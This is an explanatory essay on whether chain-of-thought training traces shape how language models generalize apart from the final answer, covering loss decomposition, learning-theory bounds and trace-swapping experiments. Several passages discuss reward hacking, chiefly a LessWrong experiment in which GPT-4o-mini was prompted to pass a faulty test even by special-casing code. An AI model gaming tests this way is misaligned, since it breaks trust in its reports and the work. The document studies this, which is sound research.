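# Does chain-of-thought training shape how language models generalize, apart from the final answer?

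## What the question means and how an experiment can test it

Chain-of-thought training means training a language model on written reasoning followed by an answer, rather than on the answer alone. Developers use it because models that write out intermediate steps do better on mathematics, programming and planning. In most of these tasks, developers can easily check the answer, for example by comparing a number with an answer key, but they can hardly check the reasoning, because someone has to read it carefully. So they usually train on the reasoning without grading it, even though it often makes up most of the text. An experiment can test fairly cleanly how much a model learns from the reasoning beyond what it learns from the answers.

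Take a beginner's programming exercise. It asks for a function, `min_of_three`, that returns the smallest of three integers, and it comes with a few test cases. At least one test case is wrong: for the inputs 10, 20 and 0 it expects 20. The correct answer is a single line, `return min(x, y, z)`. Any of these pieces of reasoning might stand in front of that line:

- Python's built-in `min` returns the smallest of its arguments. The exercise asks for the smallest of three integers. So call `min` on all three.
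- The sum of a geometric series has a closed formula, which breaks down when the common ratio is 1. So check for a ratio of 1, then apply the formula.
- `min` would do the job, but the expected output in the first test case is wrong. A special case could get the code past that test if necessary. Start with the correct logic.

The reasoning about the faulty test paraphrases a real example from *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post describes prompting GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to pass the tests even if that took special-casing, and then keeping only the programs that did not special-case. The geometric-series reasoning comes from another exercise in the same dataset and is used here for illustration.

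Suppose we train three copies of one model on thousands of exercises, with the same questions and the same correct code. The first copy gets valid reasoning throughout, the second gets reasoning about unrelated exercises, and the third gets reasoning that keeps returning to the tests and how to get past them. We then give all three new exercises with new faulty tests. If only the answers affect what a model learns, the copies should behave alike. But the third copy has been trained on a lot of text about cheating, always followed by honest code. It might cheat more than the others because the idea comes up so often, or less because the code never acts on it, and we can't tell which by reasoning alone.

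### Tokens, traces and training

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each pass through the network takes the tokens so far and produces a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, appends it and runs the network again. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares this to solving a problem on a whiteboard when your memory resets every ten seconds and you can add one word before each reset. You must work out again anything you didn't write down. Similarly, only the sequence of tokens carries over from one pass of the model to the next.

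The reasoning trace, or trace, is the text between the question and the final answer. "Chain of thought" is the older name. The final answer is the part that somebody grades or acts on, such as a number, a label, a program or an action. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) object to "reasoning trace" and "thinking trace" because both terms suggest that the text reveals a thought process that nobody has shown to be there. They prefer "intermediate tokens". Their caution is fair, but "trace" is harmless as long as it refers only to a place in the output.

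Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine what the network computes) so that it reproduces a set of examples token by token. Each example contains a question, a reasoning trace and an answer. The traces may come from people, search algorithms or a larger model. Kambhampati and colleagues describe many pipelines that keep a trace whenever its final answer is correct, without examining the steps. Traces with bad reasoning can therefore enter the training data if they end in the right answer.

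In reinforcement learning, the model writes a trace and an answer, a grader scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose developers rewarded correct answers and correct formatting but ignored the content of the trace. A good score still made the whole attempt more likely, including the trace. This is one reason to worry that traces focused on passing tests could encourage reward hacking, even when the code that follows is honest. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task.

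Generalization is how a model behaves on inputs outside its training set. A test is in distribution if those inputs come from the same source as the training inputs, and out of distribution otherwise. The LessWrong experiment tests in distribution, on held-out exercises from the dataset it trained on. Puduppully and colleagues run both kinds of test. They train small models on problems from iGSM, a synthetic collection of grade-school word problems, that need at most 15 operations. They then test on new problems of that size and on problems that need 20 to 23 operations. A model can do very well on the short problems using a method that fails on the long ones, so the two results should be reported separately.

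### What a trace does to the training loss

Write x for the question, z for the trace and a for the answer, and let p be the probability that the model assigns. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes a loss, a number that falls as the model gives the training text more probability. For a single example the loss is

−log p(z, a | x) = −log p(z | x) − log p(a | x, z).

The equality follows from the chain rule of probability and splits the loss into a trace term, −log p(z | x), and an answer term, −log p(a | x, z).

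The trace term trains the model to write this trace given this question, and the answer does not appear in that term. If the test-minded trace replaces the valid `min_of_three` trace, the trace term raises the probability of sentences about getting code past a wrong test, whatever code comes next. The trace term is also often much larger than the answer term, because the loss is summed over tokens. In *EKLAV*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) train models to judge whether a passage is relevant to a search query, and the answer is a single true-or-false token. With a 300-token trace before it, the answer would contribute one of the 301 token losses in the sum. Both terms act on the same weights, so whatever the trace term changes may also affect the model's answers.

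The trace also enters the answer term, but as context. Every group has the same target answer, but the model learns to produce it after different text, which can make the task harder or easier. In an iGSM problem about the organs of manatees in a salt marsh, the reference trace computes five quantities, the last of which is the answer, 14. A model trained on that trace can get the answer right by copying the last number it sees. If the trace is swapped for one from a different problem, the last number will usually be wrong, and the model can lower the answer term only by getting 14 from the question in some other way. So a swap removes good reasoning and also changes what the model learns from the same answer. Singh and colleagues raise a related concern about their own method, warning that when a teacher's complete trace is in the context, a student model may learn to locate the answer in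 it rather than reason toward it.

Researchers can partly separate the two terms with a loss mask, which keeps some tokens in the sequence but excludes them from the loss. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) compares a model trained on its full output with one whose reasoning tokens are masked, so that only the tool calls and final answers contribute to the loss. Singh and colleagues compare full-trace training, training with the trace present but unsupervised, and answer-only training. The separation is imperfect because, as they point out, the answer tokens still draw on the network's internal states at the masked positions, so the answer term sends a learning signal back through the trace even when the trace itself has no loss. Training also differs from testing in that the answer follows the teacher's trace during training, while the model has to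 write its own trace at test time.

### Two routes from training to behaviour

At test time there is no given trace. The model writes one and then answers, so the probability of an answer is an average over every trace it might write:

p(a | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(a | x, z), with the sum running over all traces z.

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this sum as the starting point for a training method. It distinguishes the sum from the "non-thinking" probability, which is the chance that the model gives the answer immediately after the question, without a trace. Training can change these two probabilities by different amounts.

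Suppose that on exercises with a faulty test, a model writes a test-minded trace 10% of the time and a plain one 90% of the time. It special-cases the code in 60% of attempts after a test-minded trace and 5% after a plain one, so its overall rate of special-casing is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 10.5%. If training raises the share of test-minded traces to 50% and changes nothing else, the overall rate rises to 32.5%, even though the model responds to any given trace exactly as before. If training instead leaves the traces unchanged but raises special-casing after plain traces from 5% to 30%, the overall rate rises to 33%. These rates are so close that counting only the finished programs would not distinguish the two models.

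Training traces can therefore affect behaviour in two ways. Training can change the reasoning that the model writes at test time, which then changes its answers. It can also change the weights in a way that affects answers without any new written reasoning. Levy and colleagues' account of generation suggests why these two should cover every case, since for a given question the next token depends only on the text so far and the network that processes it. The non-thinking probability is the clearest measure of the second effect. A change in how the model answers after a particular trace is a mixed case, because the weights have changed but the change may affect the answer only when there is written reasoning.

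One way to tell the routes apart is to forbid the trace at test time and see whether the difference between the models survives, though turning off the official trace can leave reasoning in the answer. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, distinguish the same two routes from weights to accuracy, one direct and one through what they call thinking engagement. They study models that can switch between a thinking and a non-thinking mode. Models that they trained only in the non-thinking mode drifted toward the thinking mode, both in their internal activations and in the number of reasoning phrases in their supposedly direct responses.

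The sum over traces also shows why correct answers don't determine which reasoning a model learns. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) derives the learning signal for a model that trains on questions and answers alone, with the trace treated as a hidden variable. When a fixed rule decides whether a trace yields the answer, the signal is an average over the traces that do, each weighted by how likely the model already was to write it. Two traces that lead to the same correct answer and were equally likely therefore get the same weight, even if they express different motives. Researchers can choose between such traces in a fixed-answer experiment, where they train groups of models on the same questions and answers but different traces, then compare how the models behave.

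### The effect to estimate

Let Y be some measure of behaviour on test questions, such as accuracy or the rate of special-casing. Train one copy of a model on examples (x, z₁, a) and another copy on (x, z₀, a). The causal effect of the trace is the difference

Y(model trained on x, z₁, a) − Y(model trained on x, z₀, a),

which in practice means an average over test questions and over several training runs, since runs differ by chance.

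The form comes from the potential-outcomes framework in statistics, which defines the effect of a treatment as the outcome with it minus the outcome without it. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies that framework to a whole stage of a model's development and asks how the model would have behaved had the stage never happened. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) applies it to a single training example. In both cases, only one of the two histories took place, so the researchers have to estimate the other. A fixed-answer experiment is easier because the treatment is narrower (the example stays, and only its trace changes) and the experimenter can run both histories, starting both copies from the same weights. It is still hard to make z₁ and z₀ differ only in the property being studied, because traces also vary in length, wording and difficulty.

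Under this definition, a trace's effect is always relative to another trace or to no trace. For example, training on reasoning focused on the tests might produce more special-casing than training on valid reasoning, but less than training without reasoning. The effect also depends on Y, the outcome measured. Two models can be equally accurate but cheat at different rates, or perform equally well on short problems but differently on long ones.

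### Faithfulness is a different question

Much of the research on reasoning traces studies faithfulness, which is easily confused with the effect of training. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, count a trace as faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. They suggest testing this by changing a step that should matter and checking whether the answer changes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) presents the idea as a diagram in which the prompt influences the answer through the trace when reasoning is faithful. Unfaithful reasoning adds a direct path from the prompt to the answer, and the trace may be no more than a plausible story.

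That diagram looks a lot like the two routes above, but it describes one finished model, so its arrows start at the prompt and its weights never change. Measuring the causal effect of training requires comparing two models whose weights differ because they were trained on different traces. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) studies finished models. It inserts text into the traces of three existing models and finds that their outputs change drastically. This is strong evidence that traces steer answers at test time, but it doesn't show how training on one sort of trace rather than another affected those models.

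Faithful reasoning and an effect of training traces on generalization can each occur without the other. A model trained on swapped traces may write irrelevant, unfaithful reasoning before answers that it computes some other way, yet the training traces may still have changed how it handles long problems. Two models trained on different traces might also each report their reasoning accurately and behave identically on every test, in which case the choice of training trace made no difference. But if a finished model's answers don't depend on its traces at all, a change in the traces it writes cannot change its answers, so any effect of training must have come through the weights.

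Validity is a separate property. A trace is valid when every step follows from the problem and the steps lead to the answer, whether or not the model relied on any of them. In iGSM, a program can check this. Puduppully and colleagues' checker requires that the trace use only quantities it has already defined, that each step use the inputs the problem prescribes, that the arithmetic be correct, and that the last step define the quantity to be found. They state that their experiments measure validity, not faithfulness.

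### Three contrasts

Studies that vary the trace do so in different ways, and the results of one comparison often get quoted in support of another.

To test whether reasoning text in the training data helps at all, an experiment can compare a model trained on reasoning traces with a no-trace control, a model trained on the same questions and answers with nothing between them. A gain over this control might come from the content of the reasoning, or from the extra tokens the model writes before answering, which give it more passes through the network regardless of their content.

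Comparing models trained on valid traces with models trained on invalid, swapped traces tests the effect of the content more directly, because both groups see reasoning text and only its soundness differs. If models trained on swapped traces do as well as those trained on valid ones, the steps did not need to be right, at least for that test. If models trained on swapped traces do no better than the no-trace control, while those trained on valid traces do much better, extra text alone cannot explain the gain. This conclusion requires both baselines, and the iGSM study includes them.

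Comparing one kind of sound trace with another tests whether strategy, style, stated principle or motive affects generalization when the reasoning is correct. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) fine-tunes models on traces from two teacher models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b, and reports that the DeepSeek traces were easier to fit but led to worse generalization. The test-minded `min_of_three` trace also belongs in this comparison. Its claims are all true, since the test case is wrong and a special case would pass it, and its final code is correct, so a validity check would not reject it. It differs from the plain trace in that its reasoning considers passing the test as a goal.

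This is why evidence about scrambled arithmetic reveals little about motives. A model might be unaffected by nonsense in its training traces, because nonsense gives it nothing to act on, and still learn a disposition from coherent reasoning about how to beat a test. It is also possible that the nonsense would affect the model and the coherent reasoning would not.

### Ways to vary a trace

Experimenters have five main ways to change a trace while they hold the answer fixed.

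- Rewrite it. The new version can reach the same answer by another strategy, in another tone or for another stated reason. This is the natural way to get two sound traces for one answer, so most questions about motive and principle depend on it.
- Swap it with a trace from another problem. The text stays fluent and consistent, but it concerns the wrong quantities. Puduppully and colleagues draw some swapped traces at random and match others to the original's number of operations, so that a difference in length can't explain the result.
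- Shuffle it. The tokens stay and their order goes. A shuffled trace still contains the names and numbers of the right problem, so it may leave the model more to work with than a swapped one does. An experimenter can also shuffle just part of the trace, which turns the damage into a dial.
- Move it after the answer. The loss becomes −log p(a | x) − log p(z | x, a). The model now learns the answer with no reasoning in its context, while the trace still contributes a term of its own. At test time the answer comes out before any reasoning, so a separate trace can no longer influence it. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) trains models in this order and also tries masking the answer, which leaves the justification as the only direct source of learning.
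- Delete it. Even this has two versions, because the training example can contain an empty reasoning block or no block at all. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) studies whether that choice affects how readily a reasoning model stops writing traces once fine-tuning begins. For a model that already reasons, then, deleting the trace can take away what the trace would have taught and also train the model out of writing traces of its own. A model trained from scratch has no such habit to lose.

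## What learning theory says a trace can add to the answer

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how many training examples a learner needs to make errors on new inputs reliably rare. It can be used to calculate how many answer-only examples one example with a trace replaces. The theorems assume idealized learners and traces that are more regular than real ones, so how well they apply to language models depends on how closely those assumptions hold.

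*CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) defines a hypothesis as a function that takes a question and returns both an answer and a trace. The learner starts with a set H of hypotheses, one of which, the target g, produced all the training data. For each training question, the learner sees g's trace and answer and discards every hypothesis that gets either one wrong. It then picks any one of the remaining hypotheses. Only the answer counts at test time, so a remaining hypothesis that answers every question correctly has zero error even if its traces differ from g's.

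Because training covers more than the test does, the usual theorems don't apply directly. One workaround is to bound the chance that either the trace or the answer is wrong, which is never smaller than the chance that the answer is wrong. For a finite H, though, this gives the same number of examples with traces as without. Altabaa and colleagues look instead at how easily a hypothesis with bad answers can escape notice. For the target g and a rival h, they define the CoT information as

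I(g, h) = −log P(g and h give the same trace and the same answer),

where the probability is over a random question. It is zero if the two always agree and infinite if they never do. For the whole set, they fix a tolerable error rate ε and take

I(ε) = inf I(g, h), over every h in H whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of questions.

The infimum of a finite set is just its smallest value, so I(ε) describes the best-disguised of the bad rivals.

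The bound takes only a few lines to derive. A rival survives one random example with probability exp(−I(g, h)), so a bad rival survives m independent examples with probability at most exp(−m·I(ε)). There are at most |H| bad rivals, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|·exp(−m·I(ε)). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for m gives

m = (log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε).

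In the standard result for answers alone, a learner needs roughly d/ε training examples, where d stands for the size of the hypothesis set. With traces, it needs roughly d/I(ε). I(ε) is never below ε, because two hypotheses can't agree on both trace and answer more often than they agree on the answer. Under these assumptions, traces never raise the number of examples needed.

Altabaa and colleagues also prove lower bounds. With fewer than log(1/δ)/I(ε) examples, there is a probability of at least δ that some hypothesis with an answer error of at least ε fits the whole sample, and no algorithm can then tell it from the target. This bound does not depend on the size of H, but another one does, and it also allows for noise in the traces, such as annotators' mistakes.

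### A rule with a rare exception

Suppose a rule accepts or rejects whole numbers drawn uniformly from 1 to 1,000. The target rule accepts even numbers except multiples of 100. Its trace records whether the number is even and, if so, whether it is a multiple of 100. A rival rule accepts all even numbers, and its trace records only whether the number is even. The two rules' answers differ only on multiples of 100, which are 1% of inputs. Their traces differ on every even number, which is 50% of inputs.

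With answers alone, the rival survives each example with probability 0.99. Ruling it out with 95% confidence takes 299 examples, the smallest m for which 0.99^m is below 0.05. With traces, the rival survives each example with probability 0.5, and five examples are enough, since 0.5^5 is about 0.03. Measured in natural logarithms, the information per example rises from 0.01 to 0.69, so one example with a trace is as informative as about 69 without. The number of examples needed grows slowly as rivals are added. If H contains a million hypotheses and all the wrong ones are at least as easy to rule out as this one, the general bound requires 25 examples with traces and 1,673 without.

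If the multiples of 100 are removed from the training data, the two rules give the same answer on every remaining number, so no number of answers can distinguish them. Their traces still differ on 490 of the 990 remaining numbers, and five examples with traces are still enough to tell the rules apart. A learner that has ruled out the wrong rule this way will correctly reject 300 at test time, even though it never saw a multiple of 100 in training.

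An appendix to *CoT Information* covers this case in general. It defines a version of I(ε) in which the test inputs determine which rivals count as bad, while the training inputs determine how often each rival agrees with the target. The same formula then gives the number of training examples needed for a low error rate on the test inputs. However, the information is no longer guaranteed to be at least ε, and it can be zero.

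Adding a third rule to H can make the information zero here. This rule writes the target's trace word for word, including the check for multiples of 100, and then accepts the number anyway. If the training data has no multiples of 100, the rule matches the target on every trace and every answer, so no number of examples can rule it out. With multiples of 100 included, it differs from the target on only 1% of examples, so the learner needs 299 examples again and the traces add nothing. More generally, Altabaa and colleagues explain that traces bring no statistical advantage if H lets any way of writing traces go with any way of giving answers. They also prove that enlarging H can lower the information but never raise it.

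A large neural network can probably represent all three rules, so whether a trace teaches it the exception depends on which rule it tends to learn when several fit the data. The bound doesn't cover that. Altabaa and colleagues analyse a learner that prefers hypotheses with short descriptions, but this preference only shrinks the numerator and leaves a zero denominator unchanged. Only experiments, such as training agents on ambiguous data, can show which rule real networks learn.

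### How large the gain is

Altabaa and colleagues first ran simulations with finite automata. These machines read a string one symbol at a time, move between a fixed set of states, and accept the string if they finish in a particular state. The trace was the sequence of states. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that traces would cut the number of examples needed by a factor of about 600. In the simulations, learners that picked at random among the automata consistent with the training examples needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer examples with traces than without. Longer strings made each trace more informative, because a longer run passes through more of the machine. The early part of the trace contained most of the information.

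The saving was much smaller in the other simulation. Each new bit depended on a weighted sum of the previous eight, and the last of 16 new bits was the answer. The theory predicted a sixfold saving, and the learners achieved about a fivefold one. The theory predicted both results well, but the value of a trace differed too much between them to give a typical figure. Neither simulation allows anything like the third rule above, because the last element of the trace determines the answer.

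The appendix's main example of transfer also uses automata. If random training strings are long enough to reach every state, the traces show all of the machine's transitions. A learner that has identified them all is right on test strings of any length, because longer strings use the same transitions. This is the theory's clearest case of training on traces producing generalization that training on answers alone might not.

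### Long chains of reasoning

A language model applies the same network at every token, and a separate line of work builds this into the theory. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, consider a rule that reads the text so far and outputs one bit. The rule runs T times, and the last bit is the answer. They measure the size of a set of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the rules can give every possible combination of yes-or-no answers.

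When a learner is trained only on answers, the number of examples it needs can stay constant as T grows, rise in proportion to T, or grow at essentially any rate in between, depending on the set of rules. Training on traces puts an upper bound on that number that doesn't depend on T, if the one-step rules have finite VC dimension.

One construction from their proof shows how little answers can reveal. Each rule holds a secret infinite sequence of bits. Given an opening stretch of that sequence, it outputs the next bit, and given anything else it outputs 0. Let T be 100, and suppose the secret sequence opens with 100 zeros. Let the prompts be one zero, two zeros, and so on up to 100 zeros. The answers to these prompts are bits 101 to 200 of the sequence, which could be anything, so knowing 99 of them doesn't help predict the last. But the trace for the longest prompt consists of bits 101 to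 200, so it contains all 100 answers.

Hanneke and colleagues' bound includes a factor that can be exponentially larger than the VC dimension. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) removes this factor and shows that learning to produce whole traces takes about as many examples as learning to predict one token. The learner in that proof could not be used in practice. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reach the same rate for binary tokens with a simple method that trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and has them vote on each token. Voting helps because a single predictor that fits every training trace can need a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of T. Their guarantee is for reproducing the entire trace, which is more than a correct answer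 requires.

Language models also sample their tokens at random, so a complete trace is only one of many possible ones. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, find that the simple comparison then no longer holds. For some sets of rules, learning from traces takes far more examples than learning the one-step probabilities to the same accuracy. Traces still have a large advantage over answers in a natural special case, where each bit's probability depends on a weighted sum of the last d bits. For chains of d² steps, learning from traces takes about d/ε examples and learning from answers about d²/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. An efficient algorithm can also learn this case from traces, but none can learn it from answers alone if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

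The computational advantage can disappear when the traces come from more than one source. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, study sources whose traces are all correct and reach the same answers through different intermediate steps. Traces from any one source would be easy to learn from. But the researchers prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that with just two sources, each covering different questions, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to do even slightly better than guessing, even if every trace is labeled with its source. In their construction, each source covers exactly the questions on which its traces reveal nothing beyond the answer. This is a worst case that real datasets are unlikely to match, but it shows that two sets of correct traces with identical answers can differ enormously in usefulness, and that checking each trace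 for correctness won't reveal the difference.

### Intrinsic dimensionality

Computing the CoT information of a language model's training set would require comparing the target with every function the network can represent. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measure a task's intrinsic dimensionality instead, which is more practical. This is the smallest number of trainable parameters a given model needs to reach a chosen accuracy on the task. They keep the model and the task fixed and change the reasoning in the training data. If one kind of trace lets the model reach the same accuracy by adjusting far fewer parameters, the model had less to learn.

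Prasad and colleagues controlled the number of trained parameters with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each of the model's weight matrices W and trains two smaller matrices B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. Making B and A thinner leaves fewer parameters to train. For every kind of trace, they trained each model with 20 or 30 sizes of B and A and recorded the smallest size that passed a common threshold of training accuracy.

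The researchers trained Gemma-3 models with about one billion (1B) and four billion (4B) parameters on problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. For nearly all the kinds of trace, a larger Gemma model wrote the reasoning, and the researchers discarded any traces that ended in a wrong answer. They tested on new GSM8K problems and on five harder sets with reworded questions, irrelevant sentences or awkward numbers. Some results for the 4B model follow, with accuracy given as the geometric mean over all six test sets.

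| Training output before the answer | Average length (tokens) | Intrinsic dimensionality (millions of parameters) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 5,246 | 7.2% |
| Filler text | 23 | 2,730 | 8.2% |
| Short reasoning | 94 | 3.9 | 32.6% |
| Short reasoning with 2 irrelevant steps | 290 | 533 | 26.3% |
| Short reasoning with 4 irrelevant steps | 485 | 2,730 | 21.4% |
| Short reasoning with 8 irrelevant steps | 879 | 1,969 | 11.7% |
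| Unrestricted reasoning | 222 | 2.1 | 42.0% |
| Reasoning with frequent checks | 547 | 2.1 | 43.8% |
| A program, which an interpreter runs | 189 | 1.5 | 46.2% |

(The first figure for parameters exceeds the size of the model because, at full width, B and A together are larger than the matrix they modify.)

Across all 14 kinds of training output, lower intrinsic dimensionality went with higher accuracy. The rank correlation (1 means the two orderings match perfectly) was 0.93 for the 4B model and 0.75 for the 1B model. The rank correlation between trace length and accuracy was only 0.31 and 0.24, respectively.

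The rows with irrelevant steps come closest to a fixed-answer experiment. When the researchers inserted steps from other problems into short traces but kept the final answers correct, accuracy fell from 32.6% to 11.7%. Length alone doesn't explain the drop, because traces with frequent checks were longer than traces with four irrelevant steps and led to twice the accuracy. The small gain from filler text also suggests that extra tokens did little by themselves, though there wasn't much filler. It's less clear what the program's lead shows, because the interpreter does the arithmetic at test time.

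The correlation of 0.93 is limited evidence. Intrinsic dimensionality depends on how easily the model reaches a given training accuracy, so we would expect it to be related to test accuracy on similar problems. The correlation also doesn't show that needing fewer parameters causes the better generalization. In another experiment, Prasad and colleagues replaced half of the short traces with incorrect ones. Intrinsic dimensionality rose roughly 700-fold and accuracy dropped to 20.6%, but the incorrect traces also ended in wrong answers, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

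A trace doesn't always make a task easier to learn. On puzzles about rotating cubes, continuing number sequences and counting rectangles, the 4B model did best when it trained on answers alone, with 49.8% accuracy against 42.2% for short reasoning and 38.8% for unrestricted reasoning. Training on answers alone also had the lowest intrinsic dimensionality on these puzzles. This comparison covers only four kinds of output.

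These measurements correspond roughly to a term in the theory. For learners that prefer short descriptions, the numerator of the bound contains the length of the target's description. A function that a pretrained model can reach by changing 2 million parameters has, in a loose sense, a shorter description than one that requires changing 2 billion. Good traces may therefore help both by exposing wrong hypotheses sooner and by making the right one simpler for the model to express.

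### Traces that the target did not write

Even when g writes every trace while computing its answer, as in the basic theory, more traces can hurt a learner that is less than ideal. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, train a small attention model on exact runs of gradient descent, a procedure that improves a guess step by step, and then let the model continue for more steps than it saw in training. When each problem came with few data points, adding training traces at first increased the long-run error, and the model learned the correct procedure only from a larger number of traces. A partly learned step can magnify its own errors every time the model repeats it. The result that traces never hurt still holds, because it concerns a learner tested on the same kind of input it trained on.

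A swapped trace breaks the assumption because it belongs to another question. Altabaa and colleagues give an extreme example in *CoT Information*, where some hypothesis gets every answer right but none gets any trace right. If the loss counts an example as wrong whenever either part is wrong, every hypothesis has 100% error and the learner may choose any of them. A learner that ignored the traces would do fine. Language models may still perform well without the guarantee, because the answer has its own term in their training loss and so correct answers still provide a signal. Puduppully and colleagues found, for instance, that shuffling a tenth of the tokens in part of each training trace barely lowered accuracy, although none of the traces their models then wrote passed the checker.

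Insincere traces are harder to classify, because they can be coherent and relevant to the question. In the LessWrong experiment, for example, the test-minded traces all lead to honest code. A programmer who never thinks about special-casing would not write such traces, so a learner that must match them rules out that hypothesis, even though it fits every answer. At least two other hypotheses remain. In one, the programmer considers special-casing but always decides against it. In the other, the programmer sometimes goes ahead, but only in cases that the experimenters filtered out. The traces therefore give the learner a good deal of information about the programmer, but not enough to determine whether the programmer will cheat on the next exercise.

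## Explanations that decide between rules the answers cannot tell apart

Traces can rule out a wrong rule that fits every training answer, as in the even-number example, but we can't tell from the theory which rule a real network will learn. An experimenter can test this by building training data on which several rules give the same answers, adding explanations that point to one of the rules, and testing the model on inputs where the rules disagree. Each test answer shows which rule the model is following. A control group trained without explanations shows which rule the model would have learned anyway.

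Developers also create ambiguous data by accident. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, from 2026, describes an attempt to teach a Gemini model to ask for clarification when a request is too vague. The researchers wrote conversations in which the model did so, and it learned to ask all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Each conversation was reasonable by itself, but together they fitted the rule "always ask" just as well as the intended one.

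### An object that is odd in three ways

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment of this kind with reinforcement learning agents. Each agent was a neural network that received an image of a small simulated room and chose where to move. The room contained four objects of various colours, shapes and textures. The agent chose an object by moving onto it, and got a reward of 1 if that object was the odd one out and 0 otherwise.

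In training, the target differed from the other three objects in colour, shape and texture. For example, three red striped triangles might share the room with one blue checkered T. An agent could earn full reward by using any one of these features or any combination of them. In the test, one object had a rare colour, another a rare shape and a third a rare texture, while the fourth had nothing unusual. If an agent walked to the object with the rare shape, this showed that it was relying on shape.

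One group of agents trained without explanations. The other three had to predict short sentences, which mentioned only colour in one group, only shape in another and only texture in the third. When an agent was next to an object, it had to predict a description of that object. After choosing an object, it had to predict a verdict, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped" in the texture group. The same objects earned rewards in every group.

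| Feature | Agents that chose by it without explanations | Agents that chose by it after explanations naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

(The figures are shares of test episodes.)

Without explanations, the agents favoured colour, which is the easiest of the three features for such networks to pick up. With explanations, they followed the feature named in the explanations more than 85% of the time, even when it was texture, which they otherwise used least. Each condition had only three training runs, but the differences between conditions are far larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of at most 7.6 percentage points. The extra work of predicting sentences cannot explain the result, since all three groups given explanations did that work and still chose different objects.

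In the agent's network, an image encoder and a memory feed several separate outputs, including one that chooses the moves and one that produces the explanation. The explanation never goes back into the network, so the agent can't use it to choose a move, and the agents needed no explanations at test time. The explanations could therefore affect the agent's choices only by changing the weights that the outputs share. Of the two routes from training to behaviour, this is the direct one, with no written reasoning in between.

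A sentence about colour could teach the network to separate colour from shape, even though the object with the odd colour always had the odd shape too. The pairing of particular colours and shapes changed from one episode to the next, so the network could not predict the word "red" from an object's shape and had to represent colour to get the word right.

### Reasons or descriptions

This account also raises a doubt about whether the explanations helped because they gave reasons. The agents got descriptions and verdicts that named the same feature. A description such as "this is striped" gives no reason for choosing anything, but predicting it still trains the network to represent texture. The part of the network that chooses moves might then use whichever feature is easiest to read.

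Some other experiments by Lampinen and colleagues support this reading. In an ordinary version of the task, only one feature identified the odd one out in each episode. Agents without explanations learned to use position and, partly, colour, but hardly learned shape or texture. Agents given either descriptions or verdicts learned the task, and those given both learned it faster. Learning to recognize the features was not enough by itself. In half of the episodes, the researchers gave some agents a cue such as "red" and rewarded them for choosing the matching object, but these agents were no better at finding the odd one out than agents without this training. The explanations may have helped partly because they came during the task they were about.

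The benefit of predicting explanations disappeared when the researchers drew them at random from all possible explanations, so that they usually had nothing to do with the room. This control is the closest these experiments come to swapping traces, and it shows that predicting just any well-formed sentence doesn't help. The researchers also tried giving the agent explanations as input instead of asking it to predict them, which worked no better than giving none. Providing explanations as input did harm when the agent also had to predict them, presumably because it could copy them without learning anything about the objects.

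Both controls measured whether agents learned a task at all, and neither used the ambiguous version. They also don't settle what to expect from a language model's trace, which is a target when the model writes it and an input for everything that follows. Lampinen and colleagues mention that this arrangement, in which the network first predicts a sentence and then receives it as input, might be useful, but they left it for later work.

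### Agents that learn by imitation

Reinforcement learning is an imperfect fixed-answer experiment because the agents generate their own training data. An agent that predicts sentences about texture may move around the room differently from one that predicts sentences about colour, and so learn from different experiences. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with agents that never acted during training. These agents learned to copy the moves of a hand-written expert program while predicting explanations. Every group copied the same expert, so the moves did not depend on which feature the explanations named.

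When the features indicated different choices, the agents again chose by whichever feature their explanations had named. The researchers describe the generalization as nearly perfect. So the effect didn't depend on agents trying things out and being corrected.

Language models also learn mostly by imitation, since they are trained to predict text that people wrote, and much of that text contains explanations. In a forum thread about a crashing program, for example, someone posts a fix and explains why it works. The fix may be consistent with several diagnoses, but the person gives only one in the explanation. If language models learn as these agents did, the explanation could affect how they handle a later crash in which those diagnoses call for different fixes.

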